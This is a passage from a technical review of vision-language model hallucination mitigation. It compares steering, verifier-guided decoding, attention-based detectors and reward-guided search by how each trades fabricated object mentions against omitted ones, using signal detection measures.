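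CEI reduced LLaVA-1.5's correct mentions from 79.6 to 68.6 per 100 annotated objects, and its fabrications from about 13.8 to 7.2, if each object is counted once. About 38% of the mentions removed were fabrications, compared with 15% of the original mentions. CEI therefore tended to remove the more doubtful mentions, as a stricter threshold for mentioning an object would.

Fazli and colleagues also ran MMStar, a test of 1,500 multiple-choice questions on perception and reasoning. A model cannot improve its score by saying less, so better evidence about images should raise accuracy. No method raised the overall score on more than one of the three models, and accuracy on fine-grained perception fell in 14 of 18 cases. But each category has only 250 questions, which gives a standard error of about three points. The models also scored only 24% to 33% on fine-grained perception, where guessing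 would give 25%. The results are no evidence of better perception, but they are too weak to establish that steering damaged it.

The study used each method's default settings, even on models the method had not been tuned for, so better tuning might improve some results. AGLA's default also samples words at random, whereas the unsteered models used greedy decoding. Fazli and colleagues describe risk suppression as a pattern in the scores and make no claim about its cause inside the models.

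### Methods that nearly keep coverage

Jung, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Attention Never Fades*, looked for a way to raise precision without losing recall. In 3,000 captions by LLaVA-1.5, they found that the share of attention on the image fell as the caption grew longer. In one example, more of the remaining image attention also went to irrelevant patches. PAI, an earlier method that amplifies attention to all image patches, raised precision from 84.7% to 90.6% but cut recall from 79.5% to 72.4%. This kind of amplification kept attention on the same patches throughout the caption, so the model tended to describe the same things again.

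SPARC amplifies an image patch only when the attention it receives jumps well above its recent average. Each jump increases the patch's influence by 10%, and the increases accumulate, so the image keeps its influence late in the caption. Precision rose by three points to 87.7% and recall by half a point to 80.0%, averaged over five samples of 500 photographs. The gain in recall is small enough to treat as no change, so the result is higher precision at equal recall, which is what better visual evidence would produce.

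Human raters gave similar results on 100 captions. They preferred SPARC to the original model for both precision and recall. They also preferred it to amplifying every patch for recall, but found it slightly less precise. At a somewhat higher strength, SPARC matched PAI's precision and had higher recall. This is close to a fair comparison of SPARC with PAI, but it doesn't compare SPARC with the original model at a stricter threshold.

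*Mitigating Entangled Steering in Large Vision-Language Models for Hallucination Reduction* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that VTI, the steering method of Liu and colleagues, works partly by ending captions sooner. VTI raises the score of the token that ends the text relative to the highest-scoring alternative. On 1,000 COCO photographs, it shortened LLaVA-1.5's captions from 99 tokens to 80 and lowered recall from 77.7% to 75.1%.

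Their alternative, MESA, is designed to isolate a direction for fabrication from other changes in how the model writes. It first learns a small change to the image features that makes the model's most likely next words resemble those it produces from degraded images. A second training goal is to keep the probabilities of less likely words the same. MESA then steers the model's activations opposite to the shift this change causes.

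With MESA, LLaVA-1.5's captions averaged 94 tokens, and the share of mentions that were fabricated fell from 13.4% to 8.6%, compared with 12.0% for VTI. Recall was 75.8%, slightly above VTI's. On Qwen-VL, the fabricated share fell from 14.3% to 8.2%, while recall was 72.7% both with and without MESA. Because recall happened to be the same, the Qwen-VL result is among the best evidence that steering can do more than suppress mentions.

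MESA's effect on recall depends on its strength and the decoding method, though. Zhang, Wang and colleagues chose the strength for this benchmark, and recall dropped sharply at the next higher strength. With various forms of sampling instead of greedy decoding, MESA lowered LLaVA-1.5's recall by 0.9 to 4.2 points.

*Tell Models Where to Deviate* (Hu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) introduced DARES, which steers the model only at some words. At each word, DARES compares the model's attention to the image with its attention to the image while reading the request. When the difference exceeds a set fraction of the average difference over the caption's earlier words (70% for LLaVA-1.5 and 80% for the other models), DARES adds a vector computed from the image features the model is attending to.

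In an experiment on LLaVA-1.5, steering at every word cut AMBER's Hal score (the share of captions containing a fabrication) from 33.2% to 4.6%, but it also cut Cover (the share of an image's objects that the caption mentions) from 50.9% to 28.2%. Steering only at selected words kept Cover at 50.3% but reduced Hal only to 22.9%. Steering at every word would therefore look better if only fabrication were measured, even though its captions left out nearly half of the objects the model had mentioned without steering.

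The full method had very different costs on different models. Hu and colleagues also used OPOPE, a test that checks whether a caption mentions particular objects, some present in the photograph and some absent. Because the tester chooses the absent objects, these captions do have a false-alarm rate. With equal numbers of present and absent objects, the rates follow from accuracy A and precision P:

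H = P(2A − 1)/(2P − 1)

F = H(1 − P)/P

The table gives AMBER's published scores and the rates calculated from OPOPE, first without DARES and then with it. The published combined scores agree with these rates to within 0.3 points.

| Model | Cover (%) | Fabricated share of mentions (%) | H | F | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 50.9 → 50.3 | 7.3 → 2.9 | 0.76 → 0.76 | 0.070 → 0.064 | 2.19 → 2.24 |
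| InstructBLIP | 53.5 → 55.2 | 18.5 → 5.8 | 0.67 → 0.70 | 0.071 → 0.064 | 1.92 → 2.06 |
| Shikra | 51.2 → 50.0 | 9.7 → 8.1 | 0.71 → 0.70 | 0.065 → 0.048 | 2.08 → 2.20 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 62.3 → 61.7 | 8.7 → 5.5 | 0.63 → 0.62 | 0.036 → 0.032 | 2.12 → 2.16 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 64.8 → 56.4 | 5.0 → 3.8 | 0.68 → 0.59 | 0.038 → 0.026 | 2.23 → 2.18 |

On Qwen2.5-VL, DARES mainly moved the threshold. The model fabricated less and omitted more, and its sensitivity did not improve. In a separate test with 300 requests, captions naming at least one COCO object fell from 278 to 238. On AMBER, increasing the steering strength lowered Hal from 20.5% to 18.5% but also lowered Cover from 56.4% to 50.6%.

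On the four older models, sensitivity rose slightly, by 0.04 to 0.14. These gains are much smaller than the AMBER scores suggest. On LLaVA-1.5, for example, the fabricated share of mentions fell by 60% on AMBER, but the false-alarm rate on OPOPE fell by only about 9%. OPOPE checks a limited sample of absent objects, so it may miss many of the fabricated objects that DARES removes. The two tests also use different photographs and annotations.

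### How much the baselines and settings matter

Large improvements can also come from a weak baseline. Hu and colleagues report that the unsteered InstructBLIP fabricated 18.5% of the objects it mentioned on AMBER, but Fazli and colleagues measured 8.4% for the same model at almost the same Cover. DARES's result of 5.8% is a modest improvement on the second figure. MESA has a similar problem on AMBER. It lowered LLaVA-1.5's fabricated share from 10.6% to 6.4%, but the other two studies measured 7.3% and 7.4% for the unsteered model. DARES's result on LLaVA-1.5 avoids this problem because its baseline agrees with that of Fazli and colleagues.

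The next table compares the methods by estimating how many correct mentions each one lost for every fabrication it removed. The estimates rely on a formula for the number of fabrications. If a caption set has recall R and a share q of the objects it mentions are fabricated, it contains about Rq/(1 − q) fabrications per annotated object, counting each object once.

| Method, model and benchmark | Recall or Cover (%) | Fabrications per 100 annotated objects | Correct mentions lost per fabrication removed |
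|---|---|---|---|
| CEI, LLaVA-1.5, COCO | 79.6 → 68.6 | 13.8 → 7.2 | 1.7 |
| VTI, LLaVA-1.5, COCO | 77.7 → 75.1 | 12.0 → 10.2 | 1.5 |
| PAI, LLaVA-1.5, COCO | 79.5 → 72.4 | 14.4 → 7.5 | 1.0 |
| MESA, LLaVA-1.5, COCO | 77.7 → 75.8 | 12.0 → 7.1 | 0.4 |
| DARES, LLaVA-1.5, AMBER | 50.9 → 50.3 | 4.0 → 1.5 | 0.2 |
| MESA, Qwen-VL, COCO | 72.7 → 72.7 | 12.1 → 6.5 | 0 |
| SPARC, LLaVA-1.5, COCO | 79.5 → 80.0 | 14.4 → 11.2 | None |
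| DARES, Qwen2.5-VL, AMBER | 64.8 → 56.4 | 3.4 → 2.2 | 7 |

The result in the last row is partly due to Qwen2.5-VL's low starting rate of fabrication. An ROC curve is usually steepest where the threshold is strict, so a model that already fabricates little loses more correct mentions for each fabrication it removes. The number of correct mentions a method loses per fabrication removed on LLaVA-1.5 may therefore be a poor guide to the number it would lose on a better model.

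None of the three methods has had the full test, which would also involve varying how much the original model says and comparing fabrications at equal recall. The results for SPARC on LLaVA-1.5, MESA on Qwen-VL and DARES on LLaVA-1.5 come close because recall hardly changed. A stricter threshold alone probably doesn't explain these gains, since it would have lowered recall. Doubts remain about the choice of settings and whether the gains carry over to other models.

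An unchanged F1 score is weaker evidence than unchanged recall. *Focus Matters* (2026) reports that its method lowered the fabricated share of LLaVA-1.5's mentions from 13.3% to 9.6%, while F1 barely changed, from 74.2 to 74.1. Since precision rose and F1 did not, recall must have fallen, from about 65% to 63% if F1 combines the overall precision and recall. That loss is small given the reduction in fabrication, but it can't be seen from the F1 score alone.

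Training can create the same incentive to say less. In *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning*, Nguyen, Yoon and colleagues (2026) point out that a model rewarded only for a low CHAIR score can earn the reward by naming fewer objects. They therefore rewarded the F1 score of the objects in each caption. The share of InstructBLIP's object mentions that were fabricated fell from 25.8% to 6.8%, while coverage fell only from 71.3% to 70.2%. Hand-written prompts against fabrication lowered the fabricated share only to 20.9% and reduced coverage to 63.1%.

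That is far better than steering achieved, but the training used COCO's object annotations, and the test counted the same 80 categories. On Visual Genome, which has more kinds of object, the fabricated share fell less, from 22.3% to 15.6%, and Nguyen and colleagues give no coverage figure for that dataset.

*Beyond Saying Less* (2026) found that several reinforcement-learning methods made Qwen2.5-VL more conservative in general. The resulting models scored lower than the original on a measure that combines faithfulness and informativeness. The paper's own method, SCAPO, raised that score using the same training data, so training against fabrication does not have to lower it.

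### Why one threshold does not describe a caption

Signal detection theory treats the presence of each object as a separate decision. When writing a caption, the model also decides what to mention, how to continue from the words it has already written and when to stop. Each of these decisions can change recall or precision even if the threshold on visual evidence stays the same.

The decision to stop matters because later parts of a caption tend to be less accurate. Nguyen and colleagues found that 2.4% of the objects InstructBLIP mentioned were fabricated when they asked for a short caption, and 27.0% when they asked for a detailed description. The increase was smaller for mPLUG-Owl, from 22.8% to 26.0% with the same prompts.

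One reason may be that attention to the image weakens during a caption, as Jung and colleagues found. Hu and colleagues also found that, under VCD, the model generally gave real objects lower probabilities and fabricated objects higher ones later in the caption. If the evidence gets worse as the caption proceeds, later mentions lie on a lower ROC curve than earlier ones. Cutting the caption short then raises average precision without improving any individual decision.

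A simple control is to truncate the original model's captions until their recall matches that of the steered captions. If the truncated captions contain as few fabrications as the steered ones, a shorter length limit would work as well as the steering method. This control would be particularly useful for VTI, which makes captions end sooner.

The objects a model has already mentioned also affect which ones it mentions next. After writing that a photograph shows a kitchen table, a model is more likely to mention chairs, whether or not there are any. In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, an unsteered model describing a living room added a dining table, a potted plant and a clock that weren't there. A method that prevents the first fabrication may therefore prevent others that would have followed, and a model that leaves out a real object may also leave out the things near it.

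Relevance is a separate reason for omission. Suppose ρ is the share of present objects that the model would consider worth mentioning if it were certain of them, and H is the hit rate among those objects. Then, if the two are independent,

recall = ρH

With ρ = 0.7 and H = 0.9, recall is 63%. If the user asks for one sentence and ρ falls to 0.4, recall drops to 36%, even though the model recognizes objects as well as before and needs no more evidence to mention one. Hu and colleagues similarly argue that a faithful caption need not mention every object, so they weight precision much more heavily than recall in OPOPE. This weighting is reasonable for a short summary, but their combined score therefore barely reflects the objects that Qwen2.5-VL stopped mentioning.

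A tester can partly separate the two reasons by asking the model about the objects it left out. If a caption of the kitchen counter omits the knife and the model then answers "Yes" to "Is there a knife?", it had enough evidence to report the knife when asked. If it answers "No", relevance alone cannot explain the omission. But the question draws attention to the knife, so a "Yes" does not prove that the model had detected it while writing the caption.

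Two models with the same precision and recall may therefore need different fixes, such as a longer length limit for one and better visual evidence for the other.

### Whether omission and fabrication have separate causes

Si, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Two Causes, Not One* that omission and fabrication have different causes, which would explain why one remedy rarely fixes both. In their account, a model omits an object when it detects the right visual features but links them to a word with low confidence. It fabricates an object when training has linked one object's visual features to the word for another object that often appears beside it.

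One example of omission is a photograph of a person holding a spoon. The model answered that there was no spoon, although the parts of it that usually locate objects attended to the right place. The example of fabrication is a photograph of a toilet, in which the model reported a sink that was not there. These examples make the account plausible, but attention to the right place does not prove that the model recognised a spoon, and two examples are too few to show how often each cause operates.

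Si and colleagues then changed the model's attention directly. When they amplified attention to the image regions that had received high attention for the object in question, the model answered "present" more often. When they amplified attention to the low-attention regions instead, it answered "absent" more often. Both effects occurred whether or not the object was in the image.

This experiment fits the threshold account well, since a push towards "present" regardless of the truth is a change in criterion. A single threshold is also compatible with omissions and fabrications having different causes. Weak links between features and words give some present objects low evidence, and learned co-occurrence gives some absent objects high evidence. Where the evidence for the two groups overlaps, a stricter threshold still reduces fabrications but increases omissions.

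The two causes matter for improving sensitivity because a method could fix either distribution without changing the other. Better links between features and words would reduce omissions at the same threshold, and training that breaks misleading associations would reduce fabrications.

Si and colleagues' method, VPFC, uses a second signal, how spread out the high-attention regions are. These regions tend to cluster when an object is present and scatter when it is absent. VPFC finds their centre and strengthens attention in a square around it. If the object is present, the square mostly covers it, which pushes the answer towards "present". If not, the square includes more low-attention regions, which push the answer towards "absent".

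How tightly attention clusters could therefore help to distinguish a real object from a fabricated one with the same yes/no margin. If this second source of evidence is independent of the first and the usual assumptions hold, the best combination of the two has

d′ = √(d′₁² + d′₂²)

The model can then fabricate less and omit less at the same time. The ROC curve is higher, but the trade-off remains because the combined evidence still overlaps and needs a threshold.

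The published POPE results for LLaVA-1.5 are broadly consistent with this. The rates below, listed first without VPFC and then with it, are calculated from accuracy and F1.

| Split | H | F | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.76 → 0.82 | 0.02 → 0.02 | 2.8 → 2.9 |
| Popular | 0.76 → 0.83 | 0.06 → 0.08 | 2.2 → 2.4 |
| Adversarial | 0.76 → 0.78 | 0.09 → 0.06 | 2.1 → 2.3 |

The gain on the adversarial split is about what a second, independent source of evidence with a d′ of 1 would add. When Si and colleagues computed the steering direction from the high-attention regions instead of the square around their centre, adversarial accuracy fell below that of the original model. This supports the idea that clustering carries useful information.

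The claim that VPFC reduces omissions without adding fabrications is only partly true, since false alarms rose on the popular split. The hit rate with VPFC also varies from 0.78 to 0.83 between splits, although it should be the same in each with greedy decoding and fixed settings. VPFC lowered the share of captions with a fabrication from 50.2% to 46.8%, but the paper reports no recall for captions, so the effect on omissions in free text is unknown.

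### What is known about newer models

Most of this evidence comes from old models with about 7 billion parameters. Fazli and colleagues tested no model released after January 2024, and MESA and VPFC used LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL, both from 2023. SPARC raised an overall caption-quality score by 5.1 points on LLaVA-1.5 but by only 1.4 on the newer Qwen2-VL. This smaller gain and DARES's loss of coverage on Qwen2.5-VL suggest that steering helps less as models improve. None of these steering studies tested a model released in 2026.

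*CapProbe* (2026) evaluates detailed captions from unsteered models by checking whether they answer many questions about the whole scene. A question is covered if the caption addresses it, and the overall score is coverage multiplied by accuracy on the covered questions.

| Model | Questions covered | Accuracy on covered questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 58.3% | 93.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 56.9% | 93.2% |
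| Qwen3-VL-8B | 59.4% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 60.4% | 93.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 62.8% | 93.1% |

These models differ much more in coverage than in accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest coverage of the models tested, at 73.7%, but it conveyed less information for its length than GPT-5.5, which covered at most 51%. All five models in the table failed questions far more often because content was missing than because it was wrong. Steering them to say less would therefore increase omissions, the more common error on this test.

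The accuracy column can miss fabrication, because a caption can invent an object that none of the questions covers. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) warns against a similar mistake on another benchmark, where a judge checks whether a caption mentions a given object. A "no" means the caption omitted the object. Counting it as fabrication would make wordy models look more truthful because they mention more, so the paper uses that judge for recall and a separate one for precision.

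## Checking single claims and adjusting the balance

A method can reduce fabrication and omission together only if it has evidence about the image that the model does not already use when choosing its words. Checking each object as the model names it can provide such evidence. The software changes the caption only where a check fails, and an operator can set how strict the check is.

### A second signal for each mention

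Some of the objects mentioned in a caption are fabricated, even though all of them passed the model's own threshold. A checker gives each mention a risk score, which should be higher for fabricated mentions than for correct ones. The usual measure of how well the score separates the two is AUROC, the area under the ROC curve.

The simplest risk score is the model's lack of confidence in the word. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucinations Leave a Grounding Signature*, combined three measures of confidence in LLaVA-1.5's captions and got an AUROC of only 0.70 to 0.73. The model can be confident in a word because of the words before it rather than because of the image. After "a kettle and a", "cup" is a good guess in most kitchens, so the model may write it confidently even if the picture shows no cup. The paper's own checker, a small classifier that reads the model's attention, reached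 0.927 to 0.939 on six models.

Under the usual assumptions, an AUROC of 0.935 corresponds to a d′ of about 2.1, and an AUROC of 0.704 to about 0.8. The table shows the share of fabrications each signal would catch at that d′.

| Correct mentions kept | Fabrications caught, attention | Fabrications caught, confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 53% | 10% |
| 90% | 80% | 30% |
| 70% | 95% | 59% |

### How verifier-guided decoding works

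Yang and colleagues call their classifier a verifier and the whole method verifier-guided decoding. It leaves the model's weights unchanged but needs some preparation for each model:

1. Let the model caption COCO photographs that are not in the test, and use CHAIR to label each object it mentions as correct or fabricated. For LLaVA-1.5, this gave about 4,000 mentions.
2. For each mention, record how much attention every attention head (one of the parallel units in a layer that distribute attention) pays to the image, and how much it pays to the first token of the input. LLaVA-1.5-7B has 32 layers of 32 heads, which makes 2,048 numbers. Add the three confidence measures.
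3. Fit a logistic regression that turns these 2,051 numbers into a risk between 0 and 1. A penalty on the weights sets many of them to exactly zero.
4. Choose a risk threshold that keeps a given share of the correct mentions, such as 90%.

While the model writes a caption, a program detects object words. Suppose the model has just written "cup". If the risk is at or below the threshold, the caption continues unchanged. If it is higher, the program returns to the point just before "cup", blocks that word and its synonyms, and lets the model continue from there. Going back takes little computation because the model stores its intermediate results for earlier words, so the program only has to discard the most recent ones. The program checks the new text in the same way and allows at most 40 rollbacks per caption.

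The first token matters because it has no visual content and receives attention when no other token is more relevant. Yang and colleagues tested the effect of removing visual evidence by masking the object named in each of 180 correct mentions and, for comparison, an equal area elsewhere in the photograph. In one attention head, attention to the image fell from 0.264 to 0.206, and attention to the first token rose from 0.488 to 0.534. In another, attention to the first token fell by 0.127, and most of that attention moved to the object word the model was writing.

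Fabrication raises attention to the first token in some heads (455 in LLaVA-1.5) and lowers it in others (569). The two effects cancel when attention is averaged over all heads, so the average has an AUROC of 0.504, no better than chance. Average attention to the image reaches 0.811 and the best single head 0.826. The regression does better because it can give each head its own positive or negative weight.

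### Why coverage holds at first and then drops

The verifier gave LLaVA-1.5 the following range of settings on AMBER. The fourth column uses the formula from the previous section, and the last column shows what coverage would be if the model lost the stated share of correct mentions without replacing them.

| Correct mentions the threshold should keep | CHAIR (%) | Cover (%) | Fabrications per 100 annotated objects | Cover without replacement (%) |
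|---|---|---|---|---|
| No verifier | 7.8 | 51.0 | 4.3 | – |
| 98% | 7.5 | 52.5 | 4.3 | 50.0 |
| 90% | 4.4 | 50.8 | 2.3 | 45.9 |
| 70% | 2.8 | 38.2 | 1.1 | 35.7 |

At the 90% setting, fabrications fall by almost half and coverage hardly changes. Going from 90% to 70% removes about ten correct mentions for every additional fabrication it removes.

Part of the reason is the shape of the ROC curve. By the normal approximation, tightening the check so that it keeps 90% of correct mentions instead of 98% catches another 27% of fabrications. Tightening it further, to 70%, catches only another 15%, because few are left to catch. Correct mentions are also about twelve times as common as fabrications before the check, so the second step would reject about 17 correct mentions for each additional fabrication it caught.

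When the software blocks a word, the model writes something else, often another real object that the caption would have left out. This is why coverage does not fall sooner. At the 90% setting, these replacements appear to make up for nearly all the correct mentions the verifier rejects. At the 70% setting, the verifier rejects more objects than the model can replace, and it also rejects many of the replacements.

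The rewritten text can also contain fabrications. This may be why fabrications fell by only 46% at the 90% setting, although the AUROC suggests the verifier should catch about 80%. When Yang and colleagues used only the confidence measures to trigger rollbacks, CHAIR rose to 8.5%, higher than with no check. A weak checker interrupts many accurate captions and misses most fabrications, so rewriting can add more fabrications than it removes.

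The unsteered model's CHAIR score of 7.8% comes from an earlier study. Another group measured 6.9%, and the score at the 90% setting is more than a third lower than even that figure.

Other models lost more coverage. On Qwen2-VL, the 90% setting lowered CHAIR from 7.4% to 1.9% and Cover from 68.4% to 55.6%. The model covered 19% fewer objects, though the threshold was meant to reject only 10% of correct mentions, so the threshold chosen on COCO was too strict for this model on AMBER. The 70% setting lowered Cover by another 15 points and CHAIR by only 0.1 points. On Shikra, the 90% setting lowered CHAIR from 11.4% to 4.3% and Cover from 51.1% to 47.4%.

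### How much of the signal comes from the image

A checker can score well without any visual evidence, because fabrications tend to come late in a caption. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* tested a rule that scores each object only by how late it first appears. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, this rule reached an AUROC of 0.834, about the same as two published methods that add up attention (0.811 and 0.840). On LLaVA-1.5-13B, the same two methods depended almost entirely on position. When the researchers deleted the sentences before an object, position accounted for 93% and 98% of the change in the methods' scores. With one type of prompt, methods that relied on position fell to near chance.

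Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2026) explain in *HaloProbe* how an object's position in the caption can make attention a misleading sign of fabrication. On average, LLaVA-1.5 attends more to the image when it names a real object than when it fabricates one. But at most positions, it attends to the image as much or more when it fabricates an object. The averages differ because attention to the image fades as the caption goes on, and fabrications tend to come later. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend in the combined data disappears or reverses within each group.

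Yang and colleagues tested how much their verifier relies on a mention's position and object category. Those two features alone reached an AUROC of 0.794. When they compared only mentions of the same category at similar positions, the verifier reached 0.882. Some of its overall AUROC of 0.935 therefore comes from position and category, but most of the signal remains without them. A verifier with an AUROC of 0.882 would catch about 65% of fabrications while keeping 90% of correct mentions.

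*HaloProbe* uses position openly instead of trying to exclude it. One classifier estimates f, the probability that a mention is correct, from training data in which correct and fabricated mentions are equally common at each position and repetition count. A second estimates g, the same probability from position and repetition alone, using their natural frequencies. The combined log-odds are

ln[f/(1 − f)] + ln[g/(1 − g)]

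The second term acts as a base rate, so a late mention needs stronger evidence than an early one to get the same score.

Zohrabi and colleagues then had GPT-5 delete the objects the detector had marked as fabricated. The table shows the results on COCO with greedy decoding. Recall is calculated from precision and F1, assuming that F1 combines the overall precision and recall.

| Model | Fabricated share of mentions (%) | Recall (%) |
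|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 15.2 → 5.2 | 67 → 62 |
| Qwen3-VL | 8.0 → 4.3 | 63 → 61 |
| InternVL3.5 | 8.7 → 5.1 | 63 → 63 |

These results are encouraging for newer models, which steering had helped less. But without the position and repetition features, the fabricated share on LLaVA-1.5 would have fallen only to 10.2%. About half of the benefit therefore depends on fabrications continuing to appear late and only once, and a different prompt could change that.

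### Training and scoring with the same labels

Yang and colleagues trained the verifier on CHAIR labels and then used CHAIR to score the corrected captions. The photographs were different, but the 80 object categories and the labelling rule were the same, so the verifier can improve the captions' scores by learning the rule's mistakes.

Suppose COCO's annotators missed a small knife on a kitchen counter. CHAIR would then count a correct mention of it as a fabrication. From many such cases, the verifier could learn that small, partly covered objects are risky to mention. It would then delete real knives from new captions, and CHAIR would count each deletion as an improvement whenever the annotators had missed the knife. Recall would not fall in those cases either, because the knife is not on the list of objects present. Most of the objects that Penquitt and colleagues found missing from COCO's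 annotations were small, so this risk is real.

CHAIR also labels some objects as fabrications when the caption mentions them without claiming they are there. Hsu, Kirtane and Huang (2026), in *Not Every Mention Is a Claim*, give the examples "a bench for people to sit on", "a painting of a ship", "no cars are visible" and "possibly a remote control". They found that CHAIR counts about half of such mentions as fabrications. Detectors trained on labels of this kind flagged 56% of such mentions on average, at a threshold that flagged 10% of correct mentions. Yang and colleagues' verifier was not among the detectors tested, but its labels have the same flaw.

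This matters little for LLaVA-1.5, in which only 1.3% of object mentions are of this type and 28% of the asserted objects are fabricated. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B the two rates are close, at 5.0% and 6.6%. A verifier for a newer model might therefore remove many statements that were not wrong, including hedges that mark uncertainty. Hsu and colleagues largely corrected the problem in LLaVA-1.5's detectors by adding about 100 labelled examples. Detectors for the four newer models needed five to ten times as many, and then caught fewer real fabrications.

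AMBER is a better test of the verifier than COCO because it has its own photographs and annotations. An even more independent test used 4,500 photographs from NoCaps, with human-verified labels from another dataset, Open Images. Without any retraining, the 90% setting lowered the share of scorable captions that named a known-absent object from 8.9% to 7.9%, while coverage barely changed, from 20.0% to 19.8%. This 11% reduction is statistically clear but much smaller than the 44% reduction in CHAIR on AMBER. Different labels may explain part of the gap. The captions were also only about 12 words long, so they had no late, error-prone part for the verifier to correct. At the 70% setting, the share of captions that named a known-absent object fell to 5.0%, and coverage fell to 15.5%.

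### Reading the image patches behind a word

A checker can look at what the model attends to, rather than how much. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Same Attention, Different Truths* that real and fabricated objects received similar amounts of image attention in layers 20 to 27 of LLaVA-1.5-7B. To find out what the attended patches represented, they used the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to an internal activation and shows the words that activation most resembles. When the model correctly wrote "suitcase", the patches it attended to decoded to word fragments such as "suit" and "lug". When it fabricated a cell phone, it attended to a blurry patch of ground that did not decode to anything like a phone.

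Their check decodes the three image patches that receive the most attention and flags the object if none of them matches the word or a close synonym. On 500 COCO photographs, it detected fabrications with a precision of 0.79 and a recall of 0.80, compared with 0.60 and 0.64 for a score based on the model's uncertainty. It needs no training, so it cannot learn the mistakes in COCO's labels, but the researchers still measured its accuracy with CHAIR.

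When the check flags an object, the software masks the attended patches and has the model write the caption again. In about two thirds of cases the fabricated object disappears, which suggests that something ambiguous in those patches prompted it, such as a round, pale shape that resembled a bowl. In the remaining third, the model still names the object but attends to another part of the image. A typical example is a microwave in a kitchen that has none, probably due to the model's learned association between kitchens and microwaves. For these cases, the software adds the words decoded from the most attended patch to the model's next-word scores.

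On AMBER, this procedure lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's CHAIR from 6.9% to 2.8% while Cover stayed at 51%. The hidden states of the patches evidently contain information that the model does not fully use when it generates a word. The evidence for newer models is weaker. On Qwen2-VL, the fabricated share on COCO fell from 12.7% to 8.3%, but Wang, Yang and colleagues report no recall figure for this model.

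### Searching for sentences with two rewards

The verifier and the logit-lens check both screen the model's text for problems, but neither can directly make the model mention more of what is in the image. *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding* (Mañas, D'Oro and colleagues, 2025) addresses both fabrication and omission by scoring candidate sentences with two reward models.

The first scores precision. It is a small vision-language model, PaliGemma, that they trained on about 30,000 pairs of responses to prefer the one without fabrications. The second estimates recall. An object detector lists what it finds in the image, and a program calculates the share of this list that the text mentions. The combined score is

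s = w · (precision reward) + (1 − w) · (recall reward)

The captioning model generates k candidates for the next sentence, usually 30. The software keeps the one that gives the caption so far the highest score, and the model continues from there. This repeats until the caption ends. An operator can change the weight w for each request without any retraining.

The table shows the results for LLaVA-1.5 in percent, with precision calculated as 100 minus the fabricated share of mentions.

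| Weight w | COCO precision | COCO recall | AMBER precision | AMBER Cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search (greedy) | 85.0 | 81.3 | 92.4 | 49.3 |
| 1 | 95.5 | 76.0 | 96.6 | 52.4 |
| 0.75 | 95.2 | 76.8 | 96.8 | 56.7 |
| 0.5 | 94.7 | 78.6 | 95.6 | 60.8 |
| 0.25 | 92.3 | 81.6 | 93.5 | 63.8 |
| 0 | 75.8 | 85.2 | 85.2 | 64.3 |

At w = 0.25, the search leaves recall on COCO unchanged and cuts the fabricated share of mentions by about half. This meets the matching rule for comparing methods, so the search has improved the trade-off. On AMBER, every weight from 0.25 to 1 improves both precision and coverage. The reward model and the detector add evidence from outside the captioning model, since each processes the image directly.

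The extreme setting w = 0 is rarely worth using. Compared with w = 0.25, it adds half a point of coverage on AMBER but loses eight points of precision, because the recall reward does not penalize naming things that are not there. For a photograph of an otter beside two frisbees, the model without the search wrote "brown bear". With the search, it correctly wrote "black otter" at w = 1, while at w = 0 it wrote "river otter" but added a boat that was not there.

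The search works even though both rewards are imperfect. The precision reward picked the better response in 82% of held-out pairs and in 68% of pairs from another dataset. The detector found only 56% of the objects in COCO photographs, and 63% of its detections were right. The choice of detector can also favour one benchmark over another. Replacing the detector with DETR raised recall on COCO at w = 0.5 from 78.6% to 82.0% but lowered coverage on AMBER from 60.8% to 53.5%.

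The balance that a given weight produces depends on the set of images. The detector found an average of 21 objects per photograph in COCO and 10 in AMBER. A caption can mention a smaller share of a longer list, so the recall reward is lower on COCO and needs more weight there.

The gains were smaller on better models. With Llama-3.2-Vision at w = 0.5, recall on COCO stayed at 71.5% and the fabricated share fell from 5.8% to 4.8%. When Mañas and colleagues instead prompted this model for an accurate description without assumptions, its captions grew from 92 to 160 words, and the share of captions containing a fabrication rose from 20.5% to 25.2%.

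The main drawback is the extra computation. On one A100 processor, LLaVA-1.5 took 1.35 seconds per caption with greedy decoding, 6.8 seconds with 10 candidates and 14.8 seconds with 30. At w = 1, the fabricated share on COCO was 5.8% with 10 candidates and 4.5% with 30, so the first ten provide most of the benefit. The method fabricated less when it chose among five candidates for each sentence than when it chose the best of 30 complete captions.

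### HallE-Control, an early dial

The idea of a continuous control is older than these methods. Zhai, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *HallE-Control*, added a single trained layer to LLaVA, just before the model computes its word scores. If e is the activation at that point, the layer changes it to

e + εWe

where W is a matrix of trained weights and the operator can set ε anywhere from −1 to +1. During training, ε was −1 for captions that named only objects an image-recognition program could detect, and +1 for captions that also included objects it had missed. The aim was to let users decide how much the model may infer beyond what it can see.

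| ε | 7B: fabricated share (%) | 7B: coverage (%) | 13B: fabricated share (%) | 13B: coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 26.6 | 32.8 | 14.6 | 36.1 |
| +0.5 | 27.9 | 34.0 | 14.4 | 32.3 |
| −0.5 | 24.9 | 35.9 | 13.8 | 33.1 |
| −1 | 20.9 | 33.9 | 6.4 | 34.4 |

The dial's effect was less gradual than its design suggests. On the 13-billion-parameter model, almost nothing changed until ε reached −1, where the fabricated share fell by more than half. The test had only 100 images, so small differences between settings mean little. The 44% reduction in the paper's abstract comes from a different experiment, in which the researchers retrained the whole model to put brackets around objects it was guessing. About 64% of the bracketed objects were fabricated.

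HallE-Control is now mainly of historical interest. Its base models are from 2023, and later methods have clearer evidence that their controls work over a range of settings.

### What each control needs

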